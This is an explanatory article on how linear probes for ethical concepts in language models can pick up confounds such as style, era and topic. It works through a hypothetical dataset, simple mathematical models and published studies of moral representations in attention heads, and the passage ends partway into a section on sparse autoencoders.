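# Confounds in probing language models for ethical concepts: separating style, era and topic from the concept itself

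## What a probe for an ethical concept measures

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to predict some property of its input text. They first used probes to look for grammatical properties, such as part of speech or verb tense. Since about 2020 they have also looked for ethical ones, for example whether an action is wrong or whether a passage appeals to fairness or loyalty. Training such a probe takes one set of texts with the concept and one without it, and the two sets nearly always differ in other ways too. They may come from different centuries, deal with different subjects or use different words. A probe that separates the sets may have learned any of these differences, and nobody can tell which from its accuracy alone.

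### From a text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called its hidden state, with several thousand entries in a model of seven or eight billion parameters. In most current models, a token's hidden state draws on all the tokens before it, so the last token's hidden state can carry information about the whole passage. For that reason, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) represents each text by its last-token hidden state at each layer. Other researchers average the hidden states over all the tokens.

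Call the chosen vector h. A linear probe gives the text a score

s = w · h + b

which means that it multiplies each entry of h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. The vector of weights, w, is the probe direction. Texts with a score above zero go into one class and the rest into the other. The points where the score is exactly zero form a flat boundary through the space of hidden states, and w stands at right angles to it. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) compares probes by these vectors, and notes that most probing studies report only accuracy and discard them.

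The training texts often come as contrast pairs, two texts meant to differ in the concept under study. For example, in one text a man sees someone running for a lift and holds the door, and in the other he presses the button that closes it. A contrast pair whose texts differ in only one or a few words is called a minimal pair.

There are two usual ways to get a direction from such texts. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and searches for the w and b that make the known labels as probable as possible. With y = 1 for texts that have the concept and y = 0 for the others, it minimises the sum over all training texts of

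−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

usually with a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because a hidden state has thousands of entries and a dataset may have only a few hundred texts. Some direction will then separate the training texts perfectly, whatever labels they carry, and only texts outside the training set can show whether the probe has found anything.

The other way needs no search. Take the average hidden state of the texts with the concept, subtract the average of the texts without it, and divide the result by its length:

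v = (mean of h with the concept − mean of h without it) / length of that difference

The score of a new text is then v · h. Yu and colleagues built directions for moral concepts this way from short written scenarios and used them to score Reddit posts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) notes that the probe's capacity to memorise labels is less of a concern in this design, because the direction comes from one set of texts and the scores from another.

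A difference of means includes every average difference between the two sets of texts, so if the compassionate texts are also longer, the vector partly reflects length. Logistic regression can ignore differences that don't help separate the sets, but it can also put most of its weight on a difference unrelated to the concept if that difference separates them more cleanly than the concept does.

### Accuracy and AUROC

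Accuracy is the share of texts that the probe puts in the right class. It depends on a score threshold, which is normally zero for logistic regression but has to be chosen by the researcher for a difference of means. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

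Suppose three texts with the concept score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, −0.2 and −1.3. With the threshold at zero, the probe classifies five of the six correctly, an accuracy of 83%. There are nine ways to pair a text with the concept and a text without it, and the text with the concept scores higher in eight of them, so AUROC is 0.89. If every score rises by 2, as might happen when all the texts come from a new source, every text lands above zero and accuracy falls to 50%, but AUROC stays at 0.89. A probe can therefore still rank new texts well when its old threshold no longer separates them, and a study needs to report both figures to show this.

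### How ethical probing began

The first attempts used sentence embeddings, single vectors that stand for a whole sentence. In *The Moral Choice Machine*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020) put verbs into ten question templates such as "Should I …?" and measured whether the question's vector was closer to that of a "yes" answer or a "no" answer. In a follow-up, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), they looked for a single "moral direction". They embedded 54 verbs in the same templates with a version of BERT, an early language model, and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a cloud of points spreads out most. PCA uses no labels, but the choice of verbs served the same purpose, since the researchers took them from the positive and negative ends of their earlier ranking and added neutral ones from between.

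The top component accounted for 25.64% of the variance. Scores along it correlated with people's yes-or-no answers to the same moral questions at r = 0.78 for 29 participants in Darmstadt and r = 0.79 for 234 recruited online. For randomly chosen sets of verbs, the top component accounted for 14.73% of the variance on average, and its correlation with the human answers was moderate at best. Scores also depended on more than the verb, since "killing time" scored 0.4 and "killing people" scored −1.0.

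It is harder to tell whether the direction is a moral one. In the 2020 study, the ten highest-scoring actions included picnicking, sightseeing and having brunch, and the ten lowest included "rot". An independent sentiment dictionary sorted the verbs the same way. Pleasantness would explain much of this ranking, and the 2021 direction uses verbs taken from it. Agreement with human answers does not show whether the direction measures morality or pleasantness, because people also tend to say yes to pleasant things.

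Later probing studies have mostly taken their labels from two sources. One is ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, wrote to test what language models know about common moral judgments. It has five parts:

- Justice asks whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable.
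- Virtue ethics asks whether a character trait fits the person in a scenario.
- Deontology asks whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a duty attached to a role, is reasonable.
- Utilitarianism asks which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it.
- Commonsense morality asks whether the narrator clearly should not have done what he or she describes.

The other source is Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns under five headings: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2024) describes the theory's dictionary as one of the largest lists of present-day English moral words. The dictionary places "compassion" and "brutality" under care, and "duty" and "overthrowing" under authority. Researchers have also written scenarios and labelled Reddit posts by foundation,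 and Yu and colleagues used both. They added scenarios about mere social convention as a control, so that a direction for care would not just represent norms in general.

### Confounds

A confound is a property other than the concept that correlates with the label in the data, so a probe can learn it instead of the concept. Style can be a confound when some writers produce the compassionate passages and others the callous ones, because the compassionate passages may have long, gentle sentences and the callous ones short, curt sentences. Era is a confound when the texts with one label are older than those with the other. Topic is a confound when all the texts about care are set in hospitals and all those about fairness concern wages.

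The data source can also be a confound. The commonsense part of ETHICS combines about 10,000 scenarios of one or two sentences, written by paid crowdworkers, with about 11,000 longer ones from Reddit. If a dataset took its wrong acts from Reddit and its harmless ones from the crowdworkers, a probe could succeed on length alone. A probe could also rely on a cue word, which is a word in the prompt that signals the concept regardless of the rest of the text. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) deals with prompts that end in "is morally" and neutral prompts that mostly end in "is typically", and a probe could tell these apart by the adverb.

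Probes for ethical concepts are unusually prone to confounds, partly because no neutral physical fact fixes the label. We can label whether a sentence's subject is plural by counting, but to label whether an act is wrong we have to ask people, whose answers may depend on the wording as well as the act. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only scenarios on which their annotators largely agreed, and drew those annotators from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Annotators in India matched 93.9% of the commonsense labels, which leaves about one label in sixteen open to dispute even among cases chosen for being clear.

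Moral language also has its own vocabulary and registers, such as the sermon, the declaration of rights and the letter of complaint. A classifier can do better than chance using vocabulary alone. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, a model that averaged word vectors and ignored word order reached 62.9% on commonsense morality, where guessing gives 50%, but it fell to 44.0% on a harder test set filtered to remove such clues. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses pairs in which both sides contain the same morally loaded verb, yet single words still predict the label with 63% accuracy.

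Moral opinion and the meanings of moral words both change over time. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) traces shifting attitudes to slavery, democracy and homosexuality through historical text. Ramezani and colleagues give the example of "discrimination", which in the 1800s meant telling things apart, such as kinds of fruit, and now commonly means unjust treatment. For *The Moral Choice Machine*, Schramowski and colleagues retrained their sentence encoder on texts from different periods, and "divorce my wife" dropped from 28th place among the rated actions in eighteenth-century books to 123rd in nineteenth-century ones. Such movement shouldn't all be read as moral change, since "torture my friend" ranked among the five best actions in the books of 1510 to 1699, and the collections ranged from about 107,000 sentences of news from 1987 to about 230 million from nineteenth-century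 books. Probing has the same problem, because opinion, vocabulary and the make-up of the archive all change together.

### A running example: impartial concern

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher wants to build a probe for impartial concern. A text shows impartial concern if it treats the interests of people outside the writer's group as counting morally. She needs clear cases, so she collects 500 passages of modern human-rights prose as positive examples and 500 passages from nineteenth-century defences of slavery as negative examples. She trains a logistic regression on 800 of the passages and tests it on the other 200. It classifies 194 of them correctly, an accuracy of 97%.

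Her two sets differ in the concept and in a good deal else:

| Property | Human-rights prose | Defences of slavery |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial concern | present | absent, according to the label |
| Period | about 1990 to 2020 | about 1820 to 1860 |
| Spelling and grammar | present-day | older spellings, long sentences with many clauses |
| Vocabulary | "dignity", "discrimination", "access" | "servitude", "Providence", "master" |
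| Topic | detention, asylum, minorities | plantation labour, property, abolition |
| Genre | reports, legal documents | pamphlets, sermons, speeches |
| Authors | organisations and their staff | individual polemicists, many of them slaveholders |
| Place | many countries | mostly the American South |
| Grounds of argument | treaties, statistics, testimony | scripture, custom, supposed racial difference |
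| Sentiment | grim accounts of abuse | flattering accounts of slavery |
| Verdict of readers today | approval | condemnation |
| Neighbouring ideas | equality, legal rights | hierarchy, paternal duty |
| Source files | digital from the start | scans with recognition errors |

Several of the differences in the lower rows could probably get a probe to 97% without the one in the top row. The 200 test passages don't reveal this, because they differ in all the same ways as the 800 training passages. The difference in the top row doesn't always hold either. Some defenders of slavery argued that it served the good of the enslaved. A passage like that professes concern for outsiders, even if the concern is false, but the researcher labeled it according to the shelf it came from.

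### Presence, specificity and use

People draw three different conclusions from a figure like her 97%, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is presence, meaning that the hidden states contain information that separates the two sets and a linear classifier can extract it. Accuracy on unseen passages supports this claim directly if it clearly beats what a classifier could achieve without the hidden states. Low accuracy is weaker evidence of absence, because a linear probe misses information the model encodes non-linearly.

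Specificity is the claim that the probe reads this concept and not another. In measurement theory it falls under construct validity, which concerns whether a score represents what it is named after. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) argues that a probe's success at predicting held-out labels does not identify which property it responds to. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) treats discriminant validity as the main check on social measures built from text embeddings, meaning that a measure must be distinct from nuisance properties such as topic, style and time. It also asks whether the measure helps predict an independent human judgment of the concept once those properties are known. The naive probe has passed no such test. This is a practical worry for ethical probes. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes trained on ETHICS gave poorly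 correlated predictions for rephrased versions of the same scenarios.

A probe's accuracy cannot establish that the model uses the information, meaning that it relies on it to produce its output. Researchers train the probe separately, after the model has finished its own training, so accuracy shows only a correlation between hidden states and labels (Belinkov 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). To test for use, they have to change the hidden states and observe the output. Belinkov reviews experiments of this kind with mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust hidden states, and the model got better at agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties that probes could read with high accuracy, and the model's word prediction did not always get much worse.

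Testing whether a language model uses the information a probe detects does not test whether the probe is specific to the ethical concept. A model that continues a nineteenth-century pamphlet has to keep to nineteenth-century prose, so it very likely uses information about the period. If a researcher removed the probe direction from the hidden states, the continuation might well change. This would show that the model uses information the probe detects, but that information could still be the pamphlet's date rather than the ethical concept.

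## How a probe comes to rely on style, era or topic

When two properties are correlated in the training texts, a probe trained to detect one usually picks up both. The proportion of each depends on how strongly the two are correlated and how strongly each shows in the hidden states. A simple model that represents each text with two numbers is enough to calculate these proportions.

### A model with two coordinates

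Let the label y be +1 for texts with the concept and −1 for texts without it, in equal numbers. Let the style s also be +1 or −1, say for modern and old-fashioned prose, and let it match the label with probability (1 + r)/2. Then r is the correlation between style and label. At r = 0 style matches the label half the time, and at r = 1 it always does. Each hidden state has two entries:

h = (a·y, b·s) + noise

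The constants a and b set how far the concept and the style move the hidden state. The noise in each entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

Among texts with the concept, the first entry averages a. The second averages b times the average style, which is (1 + r)/2 − (1 − r)/2 = r, so it comes to rb. Among texts without the concept the averages are −a and −rb. The difference of means is therefore 2(a, rb), and the probe direction is proportional to

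(a, rb)

Unless r is zero, the direction includes style, and the more strongly style shows in the hidden states, the larger its share.

Once the direction has length 1, the noise in a text's score also has variance 1. With the threshold at zero, the probability that the probe classifies a text correctly is

Φ((a² + rb²) / √(a² + r²b²)) if its style matches its label

Φ((a² − rb²) / √(a² + r²b²)) if its style opposes its label

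where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

Suppose a = 1, b = 2 and r = 0.9, so that style moves the hidden state twice as far as the concept does and matches the label in 95% of texts. The probe's direction is then (1, 1.8). It classifies correctly Φ(2.23) = 98.7% of the texts whose style matches the label and Φ(−1.26) = 10.3% of the rest. Its accuracy on data like the training set is 0.95 × 98.7% + 0.05 × 10.3%, or about 94%. A probe that used only the concept would get Φ(1) = 84% regardless of style. A probe that used only style would get 93% on data like the training set, so adding the concept improves accuracy by about one percentage point.

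The same formulas give the accuracy of a difference-of-means probe for other values of r:

| r in training | Texts whose style matches the label | Accuracy on data like the training set | Accuracy when style is independent of the label | Accuracy when style always opposes the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99% | 54% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 94% | 55% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 80% | 61% | 24% |
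| 0.2 | 60% | 80% | 76% | 57% |
| 0 | 50% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The probe loses accuracy even at r = 0.2, where style matches the label in only 60% of texts and a researcher might well consider her two sets matched. On style-balanced data, it is eight percentage points less accurate than a probe that uses only the concept. On data like its training set, it is four points less accurate, because a difference of means includes style whether or not style improves accuracy. Once r exceeds a²/b², which is 0.25 here, the probe misclassifies most texts whose style opposes their label.

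The probe trained at r = 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.97 on data like its training set and 0.64 on style-balanced data. Because it ranks examples less accurately on the balanced data, moving the threshold would not fix the probe.

The passages about human rights and slavery belong in the top row when classified by period. The model also makes the probe's task easier by giving concept and style separate entries, at right angles to each other. If the two directions overlapped in a real hidden state, even a probe pointing exactly along the concept direction would respond to style.

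### Why more data and a random test split don't help

With more training texts, the two averages get closer to their true values. But those values give the direction (a, rb), so the estimate approaches the mixture of concept and style.

More training data can slightly lower a probe's accuracy on style-balanced data. Suppose each hidden state has 4,096 entries, two as above and the rest pure noise, and the researcher trains on 800 texts with r = 0.9. Half the difference of means then has a signal part of squared length 1² + 1.8² = 4.24 and a random part of squared length about 4,096/800 = 5.12. The random part adds noise to the probe's direction, and the probe gets about 90% on data like the training set and 57% on style-balanced data. With unlimited training texts, the accuracy the researcher sees rises to 94%, while the accuracy on style-balanced data, which she does not see, falls to 55%.

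A random test split can't reveal the fault because the test texts have the same r as the training texts. Of 200 test texts, about 190 have a style that matches their label and 10 do not. The probe misclassifies about 2 of the 190 and 9 of the 10. These 11 errors in 200 look like ordinary noise unless the errors on the 10 mismatched texts are counted separately.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, turn such a count into a "spuriousness score". They divide the probe's accuracy on the mismatched texts by the accuracy of a clean probe on the same texts, and take the distance of this ratio from 1. They estimate the clean probe's accuracy by training a probe on texts that all share one value of the other property. The probe in the model would score |1 − 0.103/0.841| = 0.88, where 0 means no sign of reliance on style. The calculation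 requires some mismatched texts and a record of which they are. A researcher with only modern rights reports and old defences of slavery has no texts that are mismatched on period, so she can't calculate the score.

Belinkov noted in 2021 that researchers had not thoroughly studied the effect of a probing dataset's size and composition. *Decodability Is Not Validity* now provides some measurements from two language models and four pairs of a target property and a nuisance property, such as occupation and gender in biographies. In three of the four pairs, when target and nuisance were correlated in the training data, probes with statistically equivalent AUROC on held-out texts differed up to several-fold in how much their scores depended on the nuisance. A higher AUROC was not reliably associated with either less or more dependence.

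One of the four comparisons bears directly on r. In ordinary product reviews, negation goes with negative sentiment, while first-person writing is unrelated to sentiment. When the training data artificially linked the two, first-person writing influenced the probes at least as much as negation did. The systematic effect disappeared when the training data lacked that link, as expected from the bottom row of the table. The correlation in the researcher's own dataset is therefore the one that matters, and she can create a confound by how she collects her texts, even if the two properties are unrelated elsewhere.

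*Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict the concept but are not causally necessary for it. For comparison, the researchers deliberately trained a second vector on such features.

### When the concept alone would be enough

In the two-coordinate model, using style can improve a probe's accuracy, because the concept alone gives only 84%. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can use style even when the concept separates the two classes perfectly.

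Their theorem concerns a max-margin classifier. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training text, and a max-margin classifier has the boundary that makes this distance as large as possible. They assume the following:

- The hidden states are fixed, and the concept and the other properties occupy separate entries, centred on zero.
- The concept entries alone separate the two classes without error.
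- Among the texts nearest to the boundary of the best concept-only probe, the other entries also separate the classes.

Under these assumptions, the max-margin probe gives non-zero weight to the other entries. Probing normally uses fixed hidden states, so assuming them loses little generality, and separate entries make it easier for a probe to read only the concept. The third assumption introduces the confound, and it concerns only the texts nearest to the boundary.

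Four invented texts show how this works. Two have the concept, with hidden states (1, 0.5) and (3, −2), and two lack it, with (−1, −0.5) and (−3, 2). The first entry is the concept and the second is style. A probe that reads only the first entry classifies all four correctly with a margin of 1. Now tilt its direction by a small angle θ, to (cos θ, sin θ). The distance of the text at (1, 0.5) from the boundary becomes

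cos θ + 0.5 sin θ ≈ 1 − θ²/2 + θ/2

When θ is small, θ² is much smaller than θ, so the tilt gains more distance from style than it loses from the concept. The text at (−1, −0.5) gains the same amount. The other two texts move closer to the boundary, but they started farther from it. The best direction is (1, 0.5), with a margin of 1.12. This probe also classifies all four texts correctly, but it would reject a new text at (1, −3) that has the concept, which the concept-only probe would accept.

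Style strongly opposes the label in two of the four texts. The average hidden state of the texts with the concept is (2, −0.75), so a difference of means would give style a negative weight, whereas the max-margin probe gives it a positive one. A researcher who checked only the overall correlation between style and label would predict the wrong sign for the max-margin probe's style weight.

Something similar could happen with the slavery passages. The rights reports closest to the boundary might be procedural ones that hardly mention anyone's interests, and the closest defences of slavery might be those that profess kindness. A probe that also puts weight on period moves both groups away from the boundary, even if concern alone would be just enough to separate them.

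The theorem applies to logistic regression only in a limiting case. When the classes are separable, logistic regression approaches the max-margin classifier under mild conditions if training continues indefinitely. Penalizing large weights or stopping early prevents it from reaching that limit. The theorem also doesn't specify the size of the unwanted weight, which could be tiny. For a concept that occupies a single entry, Kumar and colleagues also prove the converse, that the max-margin probe uses the other entries only if they separate the texts nearest to the boundary. Matching style among those texts therefore matters most for a max-margin probe.

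### Weights and patterns

Logistic regression and the difference of means respond differently to a confound even without perfect separation. With a = 1, b = 2, r = 0.9 and unlimited data, logistic regression gives style about two-thirds as much weight as the concept, while the difference of means gives it 1.8 times as much. Both reach about 94% accuracy on data like the training set. On style-balanced data, logistic regression gets about 68% and the difference of means about 55%. When r is 0.2, logistic regression gets about 84% on style-balanced data, nearly the same as a probe that reads only the concept.

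Logistic regression adjusts its weights according to the errors they cause. Within each class, the texts form one cluster near +2 on the style entry and another near −2. A large weight on style puts one of these clusters far on the wrong side of the boundary, and the loss rises with that distance. A difference of means depends only on the two class averages, so the spread within a class has no effect on it.

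This advantage disappears at r = 1, when style always matches the label. Using style then carries no penalty on any text, and both methods find the direction (1, 2) and score 54% on style-balanced data. The slavery passages have the same problem with period, which always matches their label.

A logistic regression can also give a large weight to a feature that contains none of the signal it is trained to detect. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, using brain recordings. Suppose one sensor records a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). The second sensor gets as large a weight as the first because the classifier uses it to cancel the heartbeat.

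In their numerical example, two sensors have average readings of (1.5, 0) for one class and (−1.5, 0) for the other, so only the first sensor distinguishes the classes. The noise in the two sensors is correlated, and the optimal weights are proportional to (1, 2). The label correlates at 0.83 with the first sensor, 0.04 with the second and 0.92 with the weighted sum.

Haufe and colleagues call such a weight vector a filter, since it shows how to extract a signal. A pattern shows where the signal appears. For a single score, the pattern follows from the weights by the formula

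pattern = Σw / variance of the score

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the readings, which records how each pair of them varies together. In the numerical example this turns (1, 2) into a vector proportional to (1, 0), as it should. For a least-squares classifier, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each reading with the label, which for two classes is proportional to the difference of means. So a difference of means is a pattern, and the weights of a logistic regression are a filter.

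They also simulated 100 datasets with 64 sensors, in which a strong distractor was independent of the label. The weights of three kinds of logistic regression correlated with the true pattern at only 0.44 to 0.76, while the patterns calculated from those weights, and the covariance between the sensors and the label, reached 0.96 to 0.99. The weights also varied much more from one dataset to the next, because they depend on the noise. Two weight vectors for the same ethical concept could therefore point in different directions just because the background noise differs between two sets of texts. This complicates comparisons of probes by their weight vectors, like those in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*.

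A pattern is a better guide to where a signal appears, but it doesn't remove a confound. In the two-coordinate model the pattern is (1, 1.8), which correctly shows that the label is correlated with both concept and style. Erasing that direction from the hidden states would remove only part of each. Haufe and colleagues note that correlations in brain data may be natural, because two processes occur together, or artificial, because the experimenter presented two stimuli together, and that data analysis cannot distinguish the two. Likewise, the hidden states of the slavery passages don't show whether concern and modern prose occur together naturally or because the researcher put them together.

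### More dimensions than texts

Real probing datasets often have fewer texts than hidden-state entries, unlike the two-coordinate model, which has far more. Suppose the researcher's 800 training passages have hidden states with 4,096 entries. To give each passage a chosen score, she needs weights that satisfy 800 equations in 4,096 unknowns. Unless some hidden states are linear combinations of others, solutions exist for any choice of scores, and they form a space of 4,096 − 800 = 3,296 dimensions.

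Let w be one solution, and let u be any vector at right angles to all 800 training hidden states. Then

(w + u) · h = w · h

for every training passage, but generally not for a new one. One solution might rely on the treatment of outsiders, another on spelling and a third on scanning errors, and all of them classify the training passages perfectly. The training data are equally compatible with every one of these solutions, so the result depends on the training procedure.

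The usual penalty on large weights favours the properties that move the hidden state furthest, because they need the least weight to produce a given change in score. In the two-coordinate model with r = 1 and no noise, style moves the hidden state twice as far as the concept does, and the smallest weights that give every text a score of +1 or −1 are 0.2 on the concept and 0.4 on style. A century and a half of change in English prose probably moves hidden states further than a difference in moral outlook does. If so, the penalty would favour period over moral outlook.

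Haufe and colleagues stress that some penalty of this kind is still necessary when there is little data, but they also show that it does not make the weights easier to interpret. A filter with only a few non-zero weights can extract a signal that appears in many sensors.

Small datasets also produce confounds by chance. Suppose a dataset has 20 texts, ten with the concept and ten without, and 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no properties are each present in a text with probability one half. On average, about 12 of these properties will agree with the label, or disagree with it, in at least 16 of the 20 texts. With 800 texts, chance agreement or disagreement at the same 80% rate practically never occurs. Adding more texts of the same kind therefore removes accidental correlations, but the match between period and label in the slavery passages would be just as complete in 80,000 passages, because it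 comes from how the researcher chose her sources.

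## Choosing what the concept must be told apart from

A researcher's choice of texts without the concept limits what her probe direction can represent, because any properties they share with the texts that contain the concept cancel out. Comparing the same 500 moral passages with weather reports would produce a different probe than comparing them with etiquette manuals.

### Three contrasts

Studies of moral concepts in language models have mainly used three contrasts: moral text against neutral text, morally good acts against morally bad ones, and moral norms against other norms, such as those of prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence. To see what each contrast leaves in the direction, suppose that every property of a text adds its own vector to the hidden state:

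- m for moral content
- n for a judgment of someone's conduct by any norm
- e for the emotional charge of moral text, and e′ for the weaker charge of text about other norms
- v for a favourable verdict, and −v for an unfavourable one
- p for pleasantness, and −p for unpleasantness

If the first and third contrasts include good and bad acts in equal numbers, the differences of means are

moral − neutral = m + n + e

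good − bad = 2v + 2p

moral − other norms = m + (e − e′)

Real hidden states need not add up so neatly, but the sums show which rival explanations remain.

Contrasting moral text with neutral text leaves the most alternative explanations for a probe's success. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson pairs each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. A probe could still separate such pairs because only one sentence judges someone's conduct, or because one is more upsetting.

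m and n cancel in the contrast between good and bad acts because both sides have moral content. The resulting direction may therefore not be specifically moral. It could represent a favourable verdict by any standard, or just pleasantness, as with the picnics and brunches that ranked high in *The Moral Choice Machine*.

Li, Teng and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, used this contrast on 23 models and concluded that the models fail to represent the difference between opposed categories such as care and harm. They averaged the hidden states of the clearest examples in each category. One of their measures was the cosine between two opposed averages, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and they took a high cosine as a sign of indifference. But acts of care and harm share much of their subject matter.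 If the two averages are t + v and t − v, where t is the shared topic, at right angles to v and three times as long, their cosine is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8, yet a probe along v might separate the two categories well. So a high cosine could just mean that topic affects the hidden states more than the verdict does. Their clustering and linear-probe analyses do not depend on this measure.

The third contrast, between moral and other norms, rules out the judgment of conduct as an alternative explanation, because both kinds of norm judge conduct. Yu and colleagues based their social-convention control on the work of the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who distinguished moral from conventional transgressions. Their directions separated moral text from the social-norm baseline in all 35 combinations of seven base models and five moral foundations, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. These distances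 are modest, and measuring each one at the layer where it was largest inflates them. Seriousness could also explain the separation, because a theft is usually worse than a rude remark.

### Moral content, any norm, or the word "morally"

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, by Liga, Yu and Magnini, is the most thorough attempt so far to separate these explanations. It starts from prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might complete with "justified" or "wrong". Researchers can find components of the model that change its answer, but such a component could respond to any of three things:

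- the moral content of the phrase
- the judgment of conduct by any norm, including prudence and manners
- the word "morally"

The components were mainly attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. To measure a head's effect on a pair of phrases, the researchers ran the model on the worse phrase, copied in that head's output from the better phrase, and recorded how much the answer changed. They divided this effect by the sum of the effects of all heads, ignoring signs, to get the head's share. For each model, they chose the ten heads that stood out most on 73 moral pairs compared with 32 neutral ones, then tested those heads on new pairs.

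If the ten heads respond to moral content, their share should be larger on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms, whether or not the prompt includes "morally". If they respond to norms in general, their share should be the same on both kinds of pairs. If they respond to the word "morally", their share should drop sharply when the prompt omits it.

The researchers wrote 282 new pairs, with one to three tokens different between the two phrases:

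| Standard | What both phrases are about | Better act | Worse act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | A child crying at a playground | Comforting | Mocking |
| Prudence | A tent, before a first camping trip | Inspecting | Forgetting |
| Etiquette | The host, on arrival at a party | Greeting | Avoiding |
| Taste | The hedges of a historic mansion | Trimming | Hacking |
| Evidence | A surprising statistic, before citing it | Verifying | Trusting |

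Another group of descriptive pairs compared good and bad things or situations without judging anyone's conduct, such as a harvest after steady rain and one after drought. Both phrases in a pair had the same number of tokens, and the moral and other normative pairs used the same four sentence templates in similar proportions.

Five annotators rated 242 of the pairs without knowing that the pairs had been sorted into categories. For each pair, they chose the better phrase, said whether it judged anyone's conduct, and rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference depended on each of the five standards. The researchers had decided in advance to keep a pair only if at least four annotators chose the intended better phrase and at least four saw the intended kind of standard (moral, some other norm, or none). The median moral rating also had to be at least 2 for moral pairs and at most 1 for the rest.

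This left 227 pairs: 80 moral, 107 about other norms and 40 descriptive. The mean moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for those about other norms. A researcher who relied on her own labels would have kept the 15 rejected pairs, in which a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one.

Each phrase appeared in two main frames, meaning the fixed text around it. Both began with examples of something good (a sunny day at the beach) and something bad (a flat tire on the highway). After the phrase, one frame ended with "is morally" and the other with just "is". The two examples made the model more likely to continue with an evaluative word, even without "morally". The researchers scored each phrase by adding up the model's probabilities for 14 positive words, such as "acceptable" and "right", and subtracting those for 14 negative ones.

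They wrote down their hypotheses, analyses and interpretations before running any model on the new pairs. If the heads' share on moral pairs was between 0.8 and 1.25 times their share on other normative pairs, allowing for uncertainty, they would conclude that the heads had no meaningful preference for moral content. They then tested 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, half base models and half instruction-tuned versions.

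### What the heads and the hidden states carry

The ratio was 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) with the cue and 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) without it. Both intervals fall inside the range set in advance, so the heads were not meaningfully selective for moral content. They also did not depend on the word "morally", since without it their share was still four to five times that of ten randomly chosen heads.

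Differences in seriousness don't seem to hide a preference for moral pairs either. For moral and other pairs that annotators had rated as equally far apart, the ratios were 0.99 with the cue and 0.90 without. The heads also mattered at least as much for other norms as for morality. With the cue present, replacing the heads' output with its average removed a median of 23% of the models' preference for the better phrase on moral pairs and 28% on other normative pairs.

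At first the heads seemed specialised for norms, because their share was about a fifth larger on normative pairs than on descriptive ones. But the descriptive pairs were all about things, while the normative pairs were about people doing something. The researchers therefore added descriptive pairs about people, such as "Winning the raffle at the village fair" and "Losing the raffle at the village fair". After checks by three language models, 58 pairs remained.

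Without the cue, the heads had the same share on these pairs as on normative ones (ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.92 to 1.09). With the cue, their share on the new pairs was about halfway between their shares on the normative pairs and on the pairs about things. The heads seem to handle evaluation in general, including evaluation of good and bad luck. Without the descriptive pairs about people, the researchers could have mistaken the presence of a person for the presence of a norm.

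These results apply to short English phrases and verdicts in evaluative words. When the models instead had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B", removing the heads had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets in only six of the 14 models for moral pairs and seven for other normative pairs.

Although the heads treated all the norms alike, the models held information about which norm was involved. The researchers gave each model five example sentences, then had it complete "[phrase] is a matter of". The most probable of the five standards matched the annotators' choice for 81% to 92% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance. Without the cue, a linear classifier trained on what the ten heads write into the hidden state identified the standard 83% of the time. A classifier trained on the output of ten random heads did equally well, so decoding the standard from a set of heads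 doesn't show that those heads are special.

Topic could explain some of this success, since moral and prudential phrases often describe different situations. To check, the researchers wrote "twins", pairs of phrases that describe the same harm to someone else and to oneself, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. The classifier, trained only on the main pairs, picked out the moral twin in 90% of cases. This is good evidence that the hidden states distinguish harm to others from harm to oneself.

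### Cue words

The researchers also examined sparse autoencoders. These networks approximate a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned set called a dictionary. The study used 14 dictionaries and chose the features in each that separated moral prompts from neutral ones.

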